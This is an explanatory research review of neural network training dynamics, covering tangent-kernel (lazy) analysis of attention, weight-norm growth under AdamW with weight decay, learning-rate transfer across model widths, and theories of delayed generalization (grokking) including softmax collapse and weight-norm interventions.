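### What a lazy attention head would do

A lazy-training analysis keeps an attention head's initial features and changes only how strongly the output uses them. If a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, multiplying its query and key weights by $c$ while its input stays the same multiplies the scores by $c^2$. The linearization replaces $c^2$ with $1+2(c-1)$ and softmax with its linear approximation at the starting scores.

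| Query and key weights multiplied by | Weight on the first token | Weight in the linearized head | Kernel from query and key weights, relative to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 1.52 | 0.000004 |

After one doubling, the linearized head gives the first token a weight above 1 and the second a negative weight, which no real head can do. Once the head attends to only one token, small changes to the queries and keys no longer affect the output, so their part of the tangent kernel shrinks toward zero, while the part from the value weights remains. If the two tokens' scores are tied, the head keeps averaging, and the query and key part of the kernel grows fourfold when the weights double. Uniform weight growth would therefore change the kernel differently in different heads.

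### Do all the weights grow together?

The saturation proof assumes that every weight grows at the same rate, up to a constant factor. Merrill and colleagues support this by showing that the norm of every layer in T5 grows as $\sqrt t$. But a layer's norm doesn't show how its individual weights change, and the assumption also requires the direction of the weights to converge. Merrill and colleagues prefer to explain the growth by steps perpendicular to the weights. This makes convergence doubtful, because such steps change the direction of the weights, and if the steps are purely random, the direction never settles.

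Newer models provide stronger evidence against uniform growth. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) tracked the public checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the typical entry of the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector, grew from 0.020 to 0.153 in the first 300,000 steps. Over part of the same period, the trainable gain that scales the first attention layer's output fell from 0.58 to about 0.055. Because OLMo 2 also normalizes its queries and keys, its attention can sharpen only through the gains of that normalization, not through growth in the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

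### Growth under AdamW with weight decay

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at each step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a decay coefficient of 0.1 as a kind of default. Merrill and colleagues found that norms still grew with a coefficient of 0.01, but they trained for only one pass over Wikitext-2. With that coefficient and AdamW's default learning rate of 0.001, decay takes about 50,000 steps to have most of its effect on the squared norm, far more than such a run contains.

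Weight matrices stop growing in longer runs. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, tracked the typical size of weights in open Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The weights grew, peaked at around 20,000 to 50,000 steps, and then shrank toward a floor. In OLMo 2, between steps 70,000 and 300,000, the matrices stayed at 80% to 98% of the size at which weight decay and gradient steps balance.

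The exception in OLMo 2 is the embedding table, which its developers exempted from weight decay to keep training stable. Its squared size grew roughly as it would in a random walk. The embedding table of Pythia-1.4B, which is subject to weight decay, did not keep growing, and neither did that of Amber, another open model.

The exemption changes the values the network computes with. In OLMo 2, each token's embedding enters the network unnormalized, and the first layer adds its output, scaled by the shrinking gains, to that embedding.

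| Steps | Typical entry of the embedding table | Share of the second layer's input that comes directly from the embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 0.068 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.102 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 0.153 | 91% |

Nakatsuka and Kubo reproduced the shift by training small networks of the same design for 22,000 steps. When weight decay applied to the gains but not the embedding table, the embedding's share reached 77%. Decaying both held the share to 32%, and leaving the gains undecayed kept it at 5% or less. Decaying the table raised the pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats. A single number per layer would not show the shift, because the shift depends on the ratio between two groups of weights.

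### Signal or noise?

Ding also trained 70-million-parameter models and split each change in the squared norm into three terms: the overlap between the step and the current weights, the squared length of the step, and decay. Up to step 5,000, the overlap made up 88% to 94% of the total and the squared step length about 4%. Ding calls the overlap the learning signal. Its large share seems to contradict the account of Merrill and colleagues, in which perpendicular steps cause the growth.

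Momentum explains most of the contradiction. Adam's step averages recent gradients, so each step resembles the previous ones and overlaps with the current weights, which already contain them. If the gradients were pure noise, with the momentum of 0.9 that Ding used, the squared step length would account for a fraction $(1-0.9)/(1+0.9)$, or 5.3%, of the growth, and the overlap for the rest. Ding's numbers give 4.8% at step 250 and 4.6% at step 5,000.

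The size of the weights is also consistent with growth from noise. A random walk with Ding's learning rates and decay, starting from weights of typical size 0.02, would reach 0.068 at step 5,000 and 0.086 at step 20,000. Ding measured 0.066 and 0.087. The match is worse early on (0.039 against 0.031 at step 1,250), so noise may not explain all of the growth. But a large overlap with the weights is not evidence that the growth carries information about the data.

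### Weight decay and learning rates across model sizes

Developers tune the learning rate on small models and want to reuse it on large ones. They usually do this with the maximal update parameterization (µP), which grew out of infinite-width theory. Unlike the NTK scaling, µP is designed so that hidden features keep changing at any width. For Adam, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by $m$, the factor by which the width grows.

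Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, argue that this rule is right only at the start of training. They write the relative change in a layer's output $Y=WX$ as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|},$$

where $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ and $\alpha_W$ measure how well the update and the weights line up with the layer's inputs. µP assumes that the ratio of the two grows like the square root of the width, so a network 16 times wider needs relative updates 4 times smaller. In LLaMA-style language models, the ratio started out depending on width but quickly fell to about 1 at every width. Relative updates should then be the same size in small and large models.

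Weight decay determines whether Adam's relative updates shrink as µP prescribes. When weight growth and decay balance, the relative update is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Dividing $\eta$ by 16 at constant $\lambda$ makes the update 4 times smaller, as µP prescribes, but also multiplying $\lambda$ by 16 leaves it unchanged. In runs of 20 billion tokens with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the best learning rate carried over well across model sizes only when $\eta\lambda$ was held constant. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) also favors a decay that rises with model size, because it found that µP with a fixed decay breaks this transfer in long runs.

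Whether µP's assumption fails depends on the order of limits, as in the diagonal network. If the width is much larger than the batch, each token's output responds mainly to its own gradient. The LLaMA runs had about a million tokens per batch and layers at most about 6,000 wide, so interference from other tokens dominated. An infinite-width theory with a fixed batch doesn't describe these runs.

Without decay, the weights grow until their size is proportional to the learning rate. The relative update then barely depends on the learning rate and keeps shrinking. Learning rates transferred somewhat better without decay than with a fixed $\lambda$, but the final loss was slightly worse than with the best decay.

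Two studies limit the claim about decay. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) found the same best learning rate with and without decay, but its runs lasted 2,000 steps, too short for decay to take full effect in the wider model. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) raises a more serious objection, because its most stable network designs transferred learning rates without decay, and decay alone did not fix an unstable one. Decay seems to be one way of controlling relative updates, and some networks don't need it.

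### Transformers with a fixed weight norm

*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) studies nGPT, a transformer that prevents weight growth by rescaling the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length 1 at every step. It trains without weight decay or a learning rate warmup. It also normalizes queries and keys, so trainable scale factors, rather than their norms, control how sharp attention is.

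The best learning rate for nGPT did not carry over between widths. Shigida and colleagues fixed this by scaling the hidden layers' learning rate as $m^{-3/4}$. Since the entries of a unit vector shrink like $m^{-1/2}$, relative updates then shrink like $m^{-1/4}$, halfway between µP's $m^{-1/2}$ and the constant size that Kosson and colleagues recommend. For a model 16 times wider, relative updates would be 4 times smaller under µP, 2 times smaller under this rule and unchanged under Kosson's. Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred almost perfectly under their rule in runs of up to 80,000 steps.

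In experiments by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), the weight norm had little effect on the loss when the effective learning rate (for Adam, the step size divided by the norm) was held the same. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* reports 26 comparisons, on models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, between runs of the same model with very different norm schedules but identical effective learning rates. The loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average, whereas changing only the random seed in one of the models shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. A run without weight decay also reproduced the loss curve of a run with decay when its learning rate was raised as its weights grew.

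The models normalized their queries and keys, which prevents larger weights from sharpening attention by themselves and driving these runs apart. Without this normalization, the difference between the runs roughly doubled to 0.0052. It rose to 0.018 when the researchers also froze the trainable gains of the remaining normalization layers. The gains apparently compensate for changes in the weight norm, although Liu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

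Weight growth can even help training. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared weight decay with a fixed norm on a model with 4.7 billion parameters, trained with Muon on 128 billion tokens. The norm kept growing under weight decay. While the learning rate was constant, this growth lowered the effective rate, and the loss fell faster than with a fixed norm. When the learning rate followed a cosine decay throughout, the fixed-norm run ended with the lower loss. Replaying the recorded norms in the fixed-norm run narrowed the final gap to less than 0.0002. Yu and colleagues then derived a schedule based on $1/\sqrt t$, the same decline that unchecked growth produces on its own, and it beat the cosine schedule by about 0.01 in final loss.

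### What nobody has measured

No study appears to have followed the tangent kernel of a large language model through a full pretraining run. For a single sequence of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the kernel matrix would take 2.6 petabytes in single precision. The closest measurement, in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, uses a vision transformer and ten images.

The weight measurements still rule out a linearization around the starting weights. At OLMo 2's peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would shrink a matrix's starting weights to about 2% of their original size after 100,000 steps and to less than 0.001% after 300,000. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives scaling laws for nearly lazy transformers and explicitly excludes training that moves the weights out of the neighborhood of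 their initial values.

A tangent kernel computed at the pretrained weights, instead of the random initial ones, is more promising for the short training runs that adapt a finished model to a new task. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) discusses this use of the kernel.

The missing measurement of the kernel during pretraining could be made on a small scale. OLMo 2 and Pythia have public checkpoints, and a kernel restricted to the logit of the correct next token at a few hundred positions would fit easily in memory. Computing it alongside the norm of each group of weights would show whether the kernel settles when the weight matrices reach equilibrium at around 70,000 steps or keeps changing with the weights.

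## Delayed generalization (grokking) and the size of the weights

Some networks fit their training data early and generalize only much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. The usual task is modular addition, where the network sees two numbers $a$ and $b$ and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a prime $p$. There are only $p^2$ possible pairs, so researchers train on some of them and test on the rest. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs for $p=97$, with full-batch gradient descent and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed close to chance. After roughly ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

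If the initial tangent kernel predicts the early solution but not the late one, the delay in generalization is the time the network takes to leave the kernel regime.

### A kernel solution that generalizes badly

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed this explanation and tested it on a small regression problem. Their network has $N$ neurons with fixed output weights, and the target is quadratic in one direction $\beta$ of the $D$-dimensional input:

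$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2,\qquad y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2.$$

Up to a constant factor, the tangent kernel at the start of training is $x\cdot x'+\epsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$. For Gaussian inputs of variance $1/D$, its eigenvalue is $1/D$ on linear functions and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ on quadratic ones. (The paper prints $\epsilon$ in the quadratic eigenvalue, but its formula for the kernel gives $\epsilon^2$.) With $D=100$ and $\epsilon=1$, the kernel learns linear functions 50 times faster than the quadratic target. Kernel regression therefore needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of $D$. Grokking is possible between those two sample sizes, where the kernel can fit the training set but not generalize.

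The network's function depends only on the average weight vector $\bar w$ and the matrix $M=\frac1N\sum_iw_iw_i^\top$, so Kumar and colleagues could track both through training. They used plain gradient descent on squared loss with no weight decay. The test loss first rose because the network fitted the data with linear functions. It fell only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was already low and $M$ began to line up with $\beta\beta^\top$.

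The weight norm rose during these runs, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink. The network matches the target everywhere only if $\bar w=0$ and $M=\beta\beta^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$. The neurons' average squared length therefore has to go from $D$ to $\|\beta\|^2/(\alpha\epsilon)$, which can be larger or smaller than $D$. If the network's starting output is subtracted, as Kumar and colleagues recommend for large $\alpha$, the required matrix is $I+\beta\beta^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$ and the norm has to grow.

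A larger output scale $\alpha$ makes training lazier and lengthens the delay before generalization, and in the limit of large $\alpha$ the network never improves on kernel regression. A small $\alpha$ removes the delay. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the initial kernel worse for the task and also lengthens the delay, but the final test loss is lower because the network has to learn features.

Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark had earlier induced grokking on many tasks by starting from large weights, and concluded that the weight norm must reach a particular range for the network to generalize. Kumar and colleagues argue that a large starting norm matters because it makes the network nearly linear in its weights. In their two-layer network with starting weights of scale $\sigma$ and output scale $\alpha$, the relative movement of the weights and the final test loss depended on $\sigma^2\alpha$,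 so increasing the output scale could have the same effect as increasing the weights. They also removed grokking on MNIST by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 without changing the starting norm. With $\alpha=0.15$, grokking nearly vanished in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW. The transformer result is weaker evidence for their account, since under cross-entropy $\alpha$ also changes how quickly the softmax saturates.

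In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed and used the $j$-th eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix as the labels. With $j=1$ the network generalized at once, with $j=70$ it grokked, and with $j=100$ it never generalized.

### A large start with a small weight decay

Lyu and colleagues proved that a network can make this transition and calculated when it happens. Their network is smooth and homogeneous of order $L$, and its weights start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\alpha$ is large and $\bar\theta$ is a fixed weight vector at which the output is zero. Gradient flow minimizes the exponential loss plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, with $\lambda$ shrinking like a power of $1/\alpha$. They also assume that a linear classifier on the network's initial gradients can separate the training data.

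Weight decay takes the weights far from their starting values here, so the proof follows their direction instead. Write $s=\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ for the scale to which decay has brought the weights, and $\delta=\theta/s-\bar\theta$ for the change in the weights after undoing the shrinkage. Homogeneity and a first-order expansion around $\bar\theta$ give

$$f(x;\theta)\approx s^L\,\nabla f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot\delta.$$

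While $s$ is large, a tiny $\delta$ can fit the data because its effect is multiplied by $s^L$. If $\gamma$ is the kernel margin at $\bar\theta$, a margin of $q$ on the training set requires a $\delta$ of length about $q/(\gamma s^L)$. The proof gives a margin of about $\log(s/\lambda)$ in this phase. The table shows the resulting values for $L=2$, $\alpha=100$, $\lambda=0.0001$, $\gamma=1$ and a $\bar\theta$ of length 1.

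| Time | Weight scale $s$ | Tangent kernel, relative to start | Required change $\delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soon after fitting | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 23,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 34,500 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 46,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 9 |

The expansion fails once $\delta$ is comparable to $\bar\theta$, which happens when the weights have shrunk to order 1. The transition therefore occurs at a time of about $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$.

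The theorem makes this precise for large $\alpha$. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the classifier at time $(1-c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ approaches the hard-margin SVM for the initial kernel. At some time between $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ and $(1+c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$, the direction of the weights comes close to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the normalized margin. For squared loss, the kernel phase gives the kernel regression solution, and the late phase gives a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the weight norm among weights that fit the data.

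The transition looks abrupt because $\delta$ grows exponentially. $\delta$ goes from negligible to large in a time of order $1/\lambda$, which is much shorter than the delay before it when $\alpha$ is large. In the modular addition run, $1/\lambda$ corresponds to 5 million steps at a step size of 0.002, which agrees with the observed delay. Raising the starting scale or lowering the weight decay delayed the jump, as the formula predicts. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

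A diagonal linear network shows why the late solution can generalize much better. Lyu and colleagues trained one on 256 examples with 100,000 features, only three of which determined the label. The kernel phase finds the largest-$L_2$-margin classifier, which needs on the order of 300,000 examples to generalize here, while the late phase finds the largest-$L_1$-margin classifier, which needs on the order of 100. The network fitted the training set quickly, and its test accuracy later rose sharply to 100%.

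The formula for the transition time does not apply literally to that run. The starting norm was 128 across 200,000 weights, so each weight started at about 0.29 and $\log\alpha$ would be negative. The network was still lazy, because a kernel classifier that combines 100,000 features needs only a tiny coefficient on each.

### Misgrokking

The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset that favors the kernel phase by drawing Gaussian inputs, choosing a random direction, and moving each point 12.5 units away from the boundary along that direction. Trained on 32 such examples, the diagonal network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. With longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about chance, while it still fitted the training set. They call this misgrokking. The true direction uses all the features, so it has a large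 $L_2$ margin but a small $L_1$ margin, and the late phase replaced a correct classifier with a sparse one.

In matrix completion, the network has to fill in the missing entries of a table. Lyu and colleagues represented the matrix as $UU^\top-VV^\top$ and started both $U$ and $V$ at a multiple of the identity. At that point, the gradients of two different entries share no weights unless the entries are mirror images, so the tangent kernel between them is zero and learning one gives no information about the other. The kernel solution fills every unobserved entry with 0. On a $97\times97$ multiplication table with 5% of the entries visible, training fit those entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

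### Drift along the set of perfect fits

Grokking does not require a large start. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyzed gradient flow with weight decay $\lambda$ on a general smooth loss as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Over any fixed time, the weights follow the path they would have taken without decay, and they settle at a point where the gradient of the loss vanishes. Such points usually form a continuous surface in an overparametrized network. At times of order $1/\lambda$, decay moves the weights slowly along this surface, in whichever direction along it reduces their norm fastest:

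$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=-P(w)\,w,\qquad \tau=\lambda t,$$

where $P(w)$ projects onto the directions in which the loss stays flat to second order. The gradient of the loss immediately corrects any movement off the surface.

The theory doesn't require homogeneity or a kernel phase, but it does require the training path without weight decay to stay bounded, which excludes separable data under cross-entropy. The theory also covers only optimization. To explain generalization, Boursier and colleagues rely on the tendency of solutions with smaller norms to generalize better, and this can fail, as in misgrokking.

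One experiment used a random $20\times20$ matrix of rank 3 with half its entries hidden. The training loss reached zero at about time 1, when nearly all the singular values of the reconstruction were large. From about time 100, all but three of them shrank, and by time 10,000 the reconstruction matched the true matrix.

Their simplest example is linear regression with more weights than data. Gradient flow first reaches the perfect fit nearest the starting weights. Weight decay then shrinks the part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the test loss can fall long after the training loss. A linear model has a constant tangent kernel, so delayed generalization does not by itself show that a network has left the kernel regime.

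Boursier and colleagues also write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, yet Kumar and colleagues observed it there. The two groups seem to mean different things by fitting the data. When the squared loss is exactly zero, the gradient is zero and only weight decay can move the weights. In the polynomial regression runs, the training loss was low but not zero, and the remaining error was enough to keep changing the features.

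### Growing logits and the limits of arithmetic

In theory, the gradient of unregularized cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training could continue until the network learns better features. In practice, test accuracy on small algorithmic datasets often never improves. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this to rounding errors.

Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so adding a number below about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 17, the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are exactly 0. The same happens at a lead of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit. Prieto and colleagues call this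 softmax collapse. The wrong classes still receive tiny gradients, but when the researchers artificially set the correct-class gradients to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way.

*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this absorption error from underflow, in which an exponential is itself too small to represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, underflow requires a lead of about 103 and also removes the wrong-class gradients.

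The logits get this large because, once the network has fitted the training set, the gradient points mostly in a direction that scales all the logits by the same constant. In a homogeneous network that is the direction of the weight vector, so moving along it produces the weight growth that Lyu and Li analyzed. Prieto and colleagues measured how closely the gradient aligns with this direction in multilayer perceptrons, with and without bias terms, and in a one-layer transformer.

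"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When the training set was large enough for test accuracy to start rising, the rise stopped once softmax collapse began, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. When the network was trained on 40% of the sums, collapse began before test accuracy had started to rise.

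More precision only postpones the problem, so they proposed two other remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with

$$s(z)=\begin{cases}z+1 & z\ge0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-z} & z<0.\end{cases}$$

For a correct logit of 10 and a wrong one of $-10$, the ratio of the wrong exponential to the correct one is $2\times10^{-9}$, which is lost when added to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The StableMax ratio is $1/121$. With StableMax and no regularization, the same network grokked on modular addition, on sparse parity (finding the few bits that determine the label) and on 200 MNIST images, while its weight norm grew substantially. The weights should grow faster than under softmax. If the correct logit is $z$ and the others are $-z$, the StableMax loss falls only like $1/z^2$, so the logits grow like a power of training time instead of its logarithm.

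The other remedy, an optimizer called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only scales up the logits. In a homogeneous network trained with small steps, this keeps the weight norm constant, so only the direction of the weights changes. Networks trained with ⊥Grad on modular addition generalized without the usual delay.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that grokking requires neither regularization nor a falling weight norm. Their experiments support this, but the norm can still affect how long grokking takes.

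### A norm threshold, and what happens when the norm is held

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) measured the root-mean-square size of the weights at the moment of generalization. On addition modulo 97, the average was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, across five networks of width 512 comprising a transformer and multilayer perceptrons with two activation functions. The weights started between 0.12 and 0.21, so they shrank at least fivefold. A narrower network generalized when its weights had a root-mean-square size of 0.0695.

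Manir and Rupa interpret this as a threshold that architecture and activation do not affect. The evidence is thin because they ran each configuration only once. The same transformer generalized at 0.0254 with a weight decay of 1 and at 0.0160 with a decay of 5, so the value depends on the decay. They also report that a ReLU network took 6.9 times as long as a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to reach the same norm, but the GELU network had twice the weight decay. At equal decay the ratio is 3.3.

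A network that generalizes at a particular weight norm when the norm is free to change may not need that norm to generalize. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 and found that it generalized at a norm of about 55, whatever fraction of the data it trained on. They then repeated the training from the same initial weights, rescaling all the weight matrices after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. Each entry in the table is the median over 16 random seeds.

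| Held norm, relative to free training | Steps to generalize, learning rate 0.001 | Steps to generalize, learning rate 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalized at every norm, so generalization does not require a norm of 55. From 0.85 to 1.15, the delay grew exponentially, at a similar rate for four different primes. Rescaling the weights only once changed the delay by at most about 15%, because training soon restored the norm.

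Layer normalization mostly removed the effect, as scale invariance predicts. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, holding the norm of any single group of weights fixed increased the delay by at most a factor of about two. Without it, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times the free value multiplied the delay by about 100.

### Weight norm or logit scale

In an unnormalized network, larger weights produce larger logits. Truong (2026) separated the two in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature $\tau$ before the loss while holding the weight norm constant.

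For addition modulo 59, raising the fixed weight norm by 15% made the logits 1.44 times as large and lengthened the time to generalize from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Keeping the larger norm and raising the temperature $\tau$ to 1.7 brought the time back to 3,450 steps. The temperature that restored the original logit size removed 83% of the added delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for addition modulo 97. Each setting had 12 seeds. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature for each prime, the logit size at the time of generalization explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the delay, and including the norm explained another 1 to 2 percentage points. The time to fit the training data stayed near 200 steps throughout, so the temperature did not simply speed up training.

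Truong attributes the effect to the saturation of softmax and says this mechanism is absent under squared loss, where the targets fix the size of the outputs. But in Truong's own measurements under squared loss, raising $\tau$ to 1.7 still removed 64% of the delay that the larger norm had added for the prime 59, and 58% for 97. Saturation cannot explain this, but lazy training can, because dividing the outputs by $\tau$ is the same as lowering the output scale $\alpha$ of Kumar and colleagues. Lowering $\alpha$ shortens the delay by making the network leave its linearization sooner. Agarwala and colleagues had found the same effect of temperature in image classifiers. None of the three 2026 norm studies measured the tangent kernel, so their results don't show how much of the delay under cross-entropy comes from laziness and how much from saturation.

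Truong also repeated the runs at the highest norms in 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit and 64-bit results agreed at 1.15 times the free norm. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit network generalized after about 25,000 steps, with softmax collapse on 31% of the training examples, while the 64-bit network had not generalized after 60,000. Rounding errors sped up generalization here, the reverse of what Prieto and colleagues saw without weight decay. The clamping study reported that its exponential law levels off at high norms, which may be partly a numerical artifact.

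### The rival claim for spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, argue that a property of the network's representation matters more than the weight norm. (Truong Xuan Khanh is an author of this paper and of both intervention studies above.) They measure how evenly the variance of the last hidden layer's activations is spread across its principal directions. This measure, the spectral entropy, is 1 if the spread is even and 0 if all the variance lies along one direction. In 10 runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, while the weight norm grew and then levelled off.

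To test whether falling entropy causes generalization, the researchers prevented the fall by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's own. Generalization came about 5,000 steps later than the baseline's 14,360, with 10 seeds in each group ($p=0.044$). When they also rescaled the weights to follow the baseline's norm, the delay was about 8,300 steps among the 28 of 30 seeds that generalized ($p=0.00005$).

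These results show that the norm alone does not determine when the network generalizes. They do not show that it is unimportant, since matching it to the baseline made the delay longer. The mixing also contaminates the information that the output layer uses to classify each example, which could slow generalization regardless of the entropy. In multilayer perceptrons, the entropy fell without any generalization, so low entropy is not sufficient for generalization. It may be one sign that the features have changed, which the lazy-to-rich account also predicts at the end of the kernel phase.

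### Leaving the kernel regime in either direction

The estimate behind the theorem of Lyu and colleagues covers shrinking and growing weights together. A homogeneous network that started at scale $\alpha$ leaves the kernel regime when

$$q\approx\gamma\,\big(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\big)^L,$$

where $q$ is the margin it has reached. Weight decay lowers the right side while the margin stays roughly constant. Without decay, the right side is fixed, as in the diagonal network, and the margin has to grow to meet it.

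In the earlier example, with $\alpha=100$ and $L=2$, a decay of 0.0001 makes the network leave its kernel solution at about time 35,000. Without decay, the margin would have to reach 10,000, which takes time roughly $e^{10{,}000}$ under gradient flow. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax gradient for the correct class rounds to zero at a margin of about 17, so the network would stay at its kernel solution permanently. This may be why a network that starts with large weights seems to need weight decay to grok. With $\alpha=3$, the required margin is only 9, so the network can leave by growing its weights before the gradient rounds to zero.
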